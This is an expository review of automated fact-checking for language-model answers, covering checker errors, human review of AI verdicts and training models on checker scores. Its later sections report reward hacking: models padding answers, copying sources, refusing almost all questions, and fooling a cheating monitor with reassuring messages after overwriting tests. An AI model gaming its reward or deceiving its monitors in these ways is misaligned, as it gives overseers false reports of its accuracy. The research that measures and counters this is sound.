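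Poor evidence can make a checker less accurate than no evidence would. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that adding search results made language models less accurate on climate claims from social media. Replacing retrieved evidence with passages chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across the models tested. The climate result calls for some caution, because models could often guess the labels from the claim's wording alone.

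Evidence can also draw attention away from the claim itself. Zhou and Lin included claims that contradicted themselves. Their panel accepted about 1% of the false ones when judging from memory and 14% when judging every claim against a reference, so the references introduced one kind of shared error while correcting another.

### Measuring shared errors in a particular checker

A developer can measure the problem directly by crossing generators with checkers:

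1. Give the same questions to generators from at least two developers. Have people identify the false claims in their answers using original sources, and keep some true claims to measure false alarms.
2. Ask the model behind each checker the question that each claim answers, without showing it the claim or any evidence. If it gives the same wrong answer, mark the claim as an error that this checker shares.
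3. Have every checker judge every generator's claims in a fresh conversation, without revealing which model wrote them.
4. Repeat the test with no evidence, with the evidence that the checker finds, and with a passage that a person has chosen because it settles the claim.
5. Run the same checkers on planted errors.

The second step provides the two catch rates in the opening example, one for shared misconceptions and one for other errors. The crossed test then shows whether a checker is especially likely to miss errors from its own model. Suppose two models each act as generator and checker, with these invented results:

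| | False claims missed by checker A | False claims missed by checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by model A | 45% | 25% |
| Written by model B | 30% | 40% |

The models miss an average of 42.5% of their own false claims and 27.5% of each other's. Both averages include each generator and each checker once, so neither a lenient checker nor a generator with unusually convincing errors can explain the 15-percentage-point difference.

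Comparing the three evidence conditions helps locate the cause. If the difference disappears with hand-picked passages but remains with the checker's own search, the queries or the sources are the problem. If it remains with hand-picked passages, the verifier is misreading them or relying on memory. Even if there is no difference, both checkers may be missing the same errors, so the developer also needs to calculate the error consistency between them.

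Testing a checker with planted errors takes little work because the tester already knows the answer, as with the known-answer claims in DeepFact. But a checker may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model shown a wrong answer changed it 99% of the time if the answer belonged to a different question, 93% if it was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and 75% if it was plausible. A misconception that the checker shares will seem even more plausible. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) suggests that a model may detect that its reasoning is shaky but not that a fluent answer is false.

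Natural errors take much longer to collect. With 200 false claims from each generator, the 15-point difference in the example would have a margin of error of about 7 points. If 5% of a generator's claims are false, finding 200 false ones means checking about 4,000 claims. One person working at the pace of the students who labelled biographies for Zhao and colleagues would need roughly 50 hours per generator.

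Some of the sampled claims have to be ones that every model accepts, because checking only the claims the models disagree on would miss the misconceptions they all share.

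## Giving the evidence to a human reviewer

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second model to a checker helps less than its accuracy suggests. People's mistakes overlap less with a model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and unsafe behaviour by AI systems. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60 with each other, but only at about 0.41 with those of a group of three people.

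Human reviewers are slow and often less accurate than the checker, so an overseer has to decide which claims to give them and what to show them with each claim.

### Sending people the claims the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both decisions, using 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini app gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

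The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work much like SAFE and to show the quotations and reasoning behind each verdict. It rated a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left 33 on average. They then took the majority verdict of the remaining runs, and used the share of those runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

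The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time when they worked alone and without help. Taking a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. Having people judge every sentence would therefore have given worse results than using the AI rater alone.

But the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority verdict otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people:

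| | Confidence above 0.62 | Confidence 0.62 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 1,638 | 280 |
| AI right | 92.4% (about 1,513) | 60.5% (about 169) |
| People right without help | Not used | 71.3% (about 200) |
| People right with evidence from the AI | Not used | 84.5% (about 237) |

The overall results follow from these parts:

- AI alone: (1,513 + 169) / 1,918 = 87.7%
- AI and people without help: (1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%
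- AI and people with evidence: (1,513 + 237) / 1,918 = 91.2%, or 91.3% in the paper, which used unrounded figures

More generally, the gain from routing is

gain = (share of claims sent to people) × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here the share is 280 of 1,918, or 14.6%. People without help were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, so the gain is about 1.6 points.

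Routing can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and 125 of them were on sentences that no person looked at. Even if reviewers had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. A misconception that the AI repeats in all 50 runs gets a confidence of 1, so it is among the errors least likely to reach a reviewer.

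The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### What to show the reviewer

The AI rater's output had separate parts, so Jain and colleagues could show different parts to different people. They divided new sessions of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. The others saw search results, selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence, in various combinations. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, with the last figure calculated from the others in its row:

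| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Search results with quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people even more accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong, because they over-relied on the AI and made mistakes they would often have avoided without it. The AI was wrong on about two in five of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit.

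Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If an AI rater misread the Nobel website and accepted the claim that Curie shared the 1911 prize, a person who saw the quotation "Prize share: 1/1" could still reject the claim. But they might not read the quotation carefully if they saw the AI's verdict of "accurate" first.

Search results without selected quotations made little difference to accuracy, which was 68.7%. This suggests that the useful part of the AI's work was picking out the relevant passages. Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from people with no help. The two outputs contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, so some raters may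 have ignored them.

In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse where the AI was wrong than raters who were offered the same bonus but had no help.

Other researchers have found a similar effect when people check answers against a document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but people with explanations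 missed more of the wrong answers.

The explanations in that study were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the model that wrote them to justify the answer. For complicated answers, such as a study's main finding, Irons and colleagues think the full article may be safer than three paragraphs, which can leave out something important.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less harm from explanations. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Of those shown explanations, 55% to 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those shown none. Yet participants shown explanations were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. People did so 39% of the time with explanations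 of the verdict, 32% with explanations of the uncertainty and 36% with neither.

Having the evidence one click away may have protected Warren and colleagues' participants from over-relying on the AI, but Jain and colleagues' raters also had evidence beside the AI's reasoning and still over-relied on the AI. Warren and colleagues' question may also have mattered, because asking people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research invites doubt about the AI. Everyone in their study saw the verdict, so the results don't show whether hiding it would have helped.

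Evidence can mislead people as well. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A reviewer should therefore see where each quotation comes from. A cautious design for the Curie claim would show the Nobel page's address and the relevant line, ask the reviewer for a verdict, and only then show the checker's verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for the human judgement first, although they have not tested this.

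### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom had practised on earlier rounds. Without help, individual raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

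Routing still worked. Combining the AI with majority votes gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% when the voters had no help, 90.5% when they had quotations and 88.9% when they saw everything.

Practice also makes the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% hard to interpret. The lower figure came from the first round of raters, and the higher one came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. Since practised raters reached 90.3% without help, perhaps half of the rise was not due to the evidence. The ten-group comparison is fairer because the groups came from the same pool and worked over the same period. It showed a gain of 6 percentage points on the low-confidence sentences, which is about 0.9 points across all 1,918 sentences.

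The quotations may have helped newcomers find evidence that experienced raters could find themselves. If so, quotations would still be useful to an organisation whose reviewers change often. An organisation with a stable team would need to keep comparing its reviewers' accuracy with and without the quotations, since a display that helped them at first could later make them less accurate.

### Twenty minutes of research on hard questions

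In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested human review on questions that a quick search is unlikely to settle. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

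Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, which the researchers described as usually but not always correct. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After giving a new estimate, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, then gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, the first question was about the exact meaning of the word used for "cry" in one of the translations. The research questions gave no benefit. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. The results varied little between participants, so a gain of more than a percentage point or two is unlikely.

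The lists of research questions may have been poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Following the others would have taken time that people could have spent on their own ideas.

Each participant spent about 16 hours on the work, but neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing AI output, were also right 73% of the time. That group was too small for a precise comparison, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Two of its members scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

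Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of the study, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the claims in GPT-4's argument.

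If that is right, checking claims one at a time could make the problem worse. A reviewer who confirms nine true statements in an argument could become more willing to trust its one false step. But the study doesn't show that the bias caused the rise in confidence. Some online sources may have been misleading or too difficult for non-experts, and people might have become more confident in the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's argument first.

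Recchia and colleagues also tested an automated pipeline modelled on SAFE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the facts that mattered to a question, SAFE checked them against search results, and Claude used the verdicts to choose an answer. The pipeline was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. The paper doesn't explain why, but the kind of question may be the reason, since a search can confirm that a legal rule exists without showing whether the answer applies it correctly.

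In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss similar questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group was not significantly more accurate overall, but it did better on the questions the model had got wrong. As in the debate test by Jain and colleagues, seeing both sides seems to have reduced over-reliance on the model without clearly improving overall accuracy.

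### Why the two studies reached different results

Jain and colleagues found that AI help made people more accurate, at least before they had practice, while Recchia and colleagues found no benefit. The tasks were very different. The sentences from Gemini were mostly statements that a good quotation could confirm or refute, and raters who saw quotations spent about four minutes on each sentence. The legal and surgical questions also required people to apply what they found, which is difficult without training even after finding the right page.

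The studies also differed in which cases people reviewed. Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which the AI was least reliable and people had an advantage over it. Recchia and colleagues had people review every question, including those on which GPT-4 was reliable. With people at 74% and GPT-4 at 75%, the routing formula gives a loss of one percentage point.

Recchia and colleagues showed both of their main groups the AI's answer and argument before participants began their research. They never tested retrieved evidence without a verdict, so their results don't contradict the finding that such evidence can help. Their study is evidence against relying on non-experts to catch an AI's mistakes on specialist questions after reading its answer, even when they have time and a financial incentive. The DeepMind study supports showing inexperienced reviewers evidence without a verdict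 for short factual claims that the AI is unsure about. Neither study tested whether this would help with hard questions. The specialists who successfully audited a checker's verdicts in the DeepFact experiment had two advantages over Recchia and colleagues' participants: they knew the field and had already committed to a verdict of their own.

### Routing on other tasks

Two follow-up studies that Rishub Jain also led suggest that the gains from routing by confidence are hard to repeat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and people on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached only 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

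People and GPT-5-mini found the same questions difficult. On a set of questions where the model's confidence was especially low, it was right 37.7% of the time and people without help were right 28.4% of the time, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Across all questions, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide on the questions about deception, where it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These questions included a set of conversations that people judged slightly more accurately than the AI did, so confidence was unreliable on a task where human judgement could have helped.

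Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for low-confidence questions only. Human accuracy rose to 38.3%, but most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The gain on questions it got wrong was small and not statistically significant.

In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, there was more to gain from combining people's answers with AI's. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and groups of three people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always chose the better source for each question would have reached 78.0%. None of the practical methods came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results,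 accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

People's errors were more like the AI's when it helped them. People without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who could choose from up to three answers suggested by Sonnet. Shi and colleagues had hidden Sonnet's confidence and shuffled the answers to discourage people from just taking its first choice. On one set of factual questions, people were 26 points less accurate with this help, perhaps because the version of Sonnet that wrote the suggestions could not search the web. The researchers caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the difference.

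Total accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, because reviewers did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, which nearly made up for the lost corrections. An overseer who looks only at total accuracy can therefore miss the loss of useful corrections. A trial of a review interface needs to report human accuracy separately for the AI's correct and incorrect verdicts.

### When the reviewer is another AI

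To save people's time, a developer might have another model review the verdicts first. A detailed explanation can make AI reviewers reject more work, which is the opposite of its effect on people. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models 19 tasks based on restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. The reviewer saw several candidate restaurants, extracts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or failed one of the requirements.

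The researchers varied the trace, which is the assistant's account of its own work. Some recommendations came with no trace, some with a short summary, and others with a list of checks covering every requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement, and that claim was false when the recommendation was wrong.

The reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the trace. But the share of correct recommendations that they rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. The rate for the worst model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

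About 60% of the mistaken rejections happened because the reviewer could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each extract removed this complaint and, with the most elaborate trace, cut the Qwen model's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. A claim checker can likewise label each passage with the person, event or product it concerns. Even with the labels, three of the models rejected more correct work as the traces became more detailed. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, they often concluded that it did not. Some verifiers similarly confuse missing evidence with contradiction.

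The experiment doesn't show that people and models generally err in opposite directions. No people did these tasks, and the review that exposed each error was always on the screen. A trace might still contain an error that is harder to find.

False alarms from an AI reviewer send correct work back to people, which can cancel out the work the reviewer was meant to save. When the generator is accurate, most flags may already be false. In these tests, a detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms by 21 percentage points. If correct and incorrect recommendations were equally common, this extra caution would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

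Routing by confidence would not have caught the Qwen model's mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the trace before giving it to a susceptible model, and measuring how often each reviewer rejects work known to be correct.

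## Training a model on the checker's verdicts

Because the checker scores every answer, a developer can also train the generator to write answers that score higher, which should reduce false claims before anyone reviews the answers. But training rewards anything that raises the score, including exploiting the checker's mistakes.

### From verdicts to a training signal

One way to use the scores is to rank pairs of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and scored them with VeriScore. For each question, they picked the two answers that differed most in factual precision, requiring a gap of more than 10 percentage points and lengths within about 10% of each other. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the more precise answer in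 each pair. Precise answers tend to be shorter, so without the length requirement the model could learn simply to write less.

The pairs stay the same throughout training, even as the model's answers change. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers that the model writes during training. In the version Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, the model writes four answers to a question, and training makes those that score above their average more likely and the others less likely.

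This training requires a fast checker. Four answers to each of 4,000 questions require 16,000 checks. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per check, so running them one after another would take 22 days. The researchers ran its searches and model calls in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

### A reward with three terms

Their reward for an answer is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

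where S and T are again the numbers of supported and total claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the base model, meaning the model before this training, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The precision term, S / (T + 1), is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this also favours longer answers when precision is equal:

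| Answer | S | T | Precision term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nine true claims and one false | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |
| The same, with the false claim deleted | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| The same, with the false claim corrected | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Nine true claims, one false, and 20 true but irrelevant | 29 | 30 | 0.94 |

An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.94, which is more than the model would get by correcting its mistake.

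The detail term, λ log(1 + S), rewards supported claims directly, so it further increases the reward for padding, although each extra claim adds less than the one before.

The relevance term, μJ, should discourage padding, but its weight was only 0.1. Without the detail term, the ten-claim answer scores 0.92 if the judge prefers it to the base model's answer, while the padded answer scores 0.94 even if it is not preferred.

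Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this behaviour in early experiments. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### What each term changed

The researchers trained versions of the model with different combinations of terms and tested them on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the base model's:

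| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

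The version with the highest precision had the least popular answers. The researchers found that it had inflated both its precision and its detail with general statements that were true but less relevant. Replacing the detail term with the relevance term fixed most of the problem. Precision was still 23.1 points above the base model's, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. The researchers made this their main model.

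DPO reached almost the same precision, at 67.8%, but GPT-4o rated its answers better in only 37.8% of comparisons. The training method explains only part of the gap between DPO and the main model, because the DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while the main model was also rewarded for relevance. Reinforcement learning on the precision term alone produced answers that GPT-4o rated better in 43.5% of comparisons, so the relevance term accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

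The final evaluation also used VeriScore, but with different language models from those that ran it during training. A weakness in the method itself, such as counting irrelevant claims, would therefore raise both the reward and the reported precision. No person checked the answers, because the researchers considered it too expensive.

### Five methods, retrained by someone else

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual, including this one, which they call FactGRPO. None reproduced in full:

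| Method | What it rewards | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on factual questions and helpfulness on others | Factuality improved, but a judge preferred its answers to those from standard training 38% of the time, against 51% in the original paper |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with well-supported claims | The released model beat its base model by 2.7 points; a smaller model, retrained without some of the original data, lost 2.6 |
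| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for refusing | The released model's score rose, but it refused 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance, as above | Precision rose by 1 to 3 points, against about 20 in the original paper |
| FAITH | Short answers that match a reference, given an estimate of what the model knows | Precision rose by an average of 0.3 points, against 1.2 for the same version in the original paper, and the model never refused |

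KnowRL shows that a model's accuracy score can rise even as it gives fewer correct answers. On a set of 500 short questions, accuracy calculated without counting refusals rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and compared them on the same questions. No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. On biographies, the untrained model's precision was 35%, and the four methods that produced full-length answers scored between 28% and 34%. FAITH scored 37%, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO had one small but statistically significant gain, 0.017 in F1@K after irrelevant claims were removed, but it was no longer significant when K was raised from 20 to 23.

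The rewards tended to favour length, format or brevity over factuality. FAITH's training used short reference answers, so the model learned to write short answers even when asked for a biography. KnowRL's reward looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which doesn't work for ordinary questions, and the biographies from the model trained with it became longer and less precise. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every reward, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above the FLAME-trained model's.

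True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. This was the lowest rate among the methods with full-length answers, and the untrained model averaged slightly more of these claims per biography (about 1.4, against 1.1 for FactGRPO), so the figure doesn't show that the reward caused the padding. However, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, which is better evidence of the weakness. When the model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it described what garden designers do instead, and that answer earned 0.93 for precision.

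The study has acknowledged limits. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained each method once, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and its reward barely rose. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the published gain.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, also trained models with a VeriScore reward. F1@K rose from 61.5% to 68.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 points on three Qwen3 models, so the benefit seems to depend on the starting model. They also used VeriScore to measure F1@K, so their result has the same weakness as the original one.

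### Why the score stops measuring accuracy

Suppose a generator's answers contain 100 false claims. Eighty are wrong dates, which the checker always catches, and 20 are false statements about people's motives, which it always accepts. An audit before training would find that the checker misses 20% of false claims.

If training removes the wrong dates, the answers become much more accurate. But the checker accepts all 20 remaining errors, so its miss rate is now 100% and it reports no errors. If the model instead replaces the wrong dates with 80 more false statements about motives, the answers are as bad as before, and the checker still reports no errors. The score is the same in both cases, so a checker used as a reward no longer independently measures the model it trained. Any correction based on the old miss rate will also be wrong.

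Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a change of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a list of criteria, such as facts the answer should mention, and the reward depended on which criteria GPT-4o-mini judged the answer to meet. A panel of three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect the training.

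On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them.

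A checker's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, partly because a model can learn to exploit any regular pattern in the checker's mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. A language-model judge penalised answers that looked like cheating, but the model learned to add explanations and reassuring printed messages that fooled the judge. The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even one with 70% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, because its mistakes had no pattern to exploit.

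### Rewards that are harder to pad

An all-or-nothing reward removes the benefit of padding. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An answer with nine true claims and one false claim gets 0, however many more true claims the model adds. To save time, the verifier checks the whole answer at once rather than claim by claim.

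On Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward cut it nearly as much, to 40.6%, but reduced general helpfulness more. The score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward and only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

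Partial credit seems to be the main cause of padding. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model again drifted towards true but less relevant statements. The all-or-nothing reward avoids partial credit, but an answer that says almost nothing can earn it because it contains no contradictions. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and when the researchers made this penalty too weak, the answers became very short and uninformative.

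Luo and colleagues found no advantage for the all-or-nothing reward. Training Llama 3.1 8B and the three Qwen3 models with it produced scores within a point of those from the VeriScore reward. But their measure gives irrelevant claims full credit, so it could not have detected the main benefit that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported.

A model that answers from supplied documents can also raise its reward by copying from them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the documents supported. The reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%. The answers also contained the expected information less often. Adding a penalty for copying led the model to decline to answer 65% of the questions.

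Their solution gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that the documents support, and that say more than the question already does. It scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence earns no credit even in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method typically cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. However, it also makes the model answer some questions that the documents can't settle.

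Repeated claims can inflate a reward in the same way as irrelevant ones. VeriScore counted the claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported facts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained on claim verdicts, in which claims with the same meaning are grouped and each group counts once.

A developer could also reward recall against a list of important facts, so that irrelevant claims earn nothing. Relying on such a list can be risky. Mahmoud and colleagues used criteria that put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and very little on errors it should avoid. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, the panel, judging without those criteria, preferred the untrained model's medical answers on 78% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, but on a seven-point scale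 they scored 0.85 points lower on factual correctness and 1.10 points lower on relevance. A reward for recall therefore needs to be combined with a reward for precision.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A model that earns nothing for admitting ignorance has no incentive to do so. But too much credit can teach it to refuse everything. Let c be the reward for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and a for abstaining. Answering pays better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than

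(a − w) / (c − w)

KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above 2/3. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question would maximize its expected reward by refusing them all. In four of the five KnowRL training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In the fifth, which used a preparatory training stage and the settings in the original paper, it refused only 0.2%.

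Chen, Asai and colleagues designed a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for "I don't know". Answering therefore never earns more than abstaining, and it earns as much only when the model is certain to be right. The model keeps answering only because training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. This worked reasonably well in their tests. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B model abstained 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

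When a model knows part of an answer, refusing the whole question withholds that part. In tests by Luo and colleagues, models trained to abstain lost 23 to 37 points, although the scoring exaggerates the loss by giving every refusal zero. Luo and colleagues instead used VeriScore's verdicts to train models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. This raised the score by 3 to 10 points.

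### Keeping a checker out of training

A developer can measure the model with a separate checker that never affects the reward. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's training score rose throughout, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer watching only the training score would have missed this decline and had no reason to stop training.

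The separate checker loses some of its independence if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose which version of the model to keep, since this also selects for answers that the checker wrongly accepts. It may also share weaknesses with the checker used in training. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A separate checker should therefore differ from the training checker in its model, its sources and its way of splitting answers into claims, although this won't remove every shared error.

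*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the reward during training by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template to score well. It also measures the model with a separate judge, but acknowledges that the judge's own errors might change as the model does.

Human audits can test for this. Pham and colleagues had people check Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 250 questions, and the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. This is better evidence of a real improvement than any automatic score in these studies, although the audit covered only one of the paper's four models.

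None of these studies repeated a human audit during training to decide when to stop. A developer that can afford the training could probably afford the audits too, since checking 300 answers at FActScore's rate of $4 each would cost $1,200. Each audit would need enough claims from that version of the model to show whether the checker had become less reliable. Amatya and colleagues audited only 50 claims from each model, too few to show this for VeriScore on any of them.

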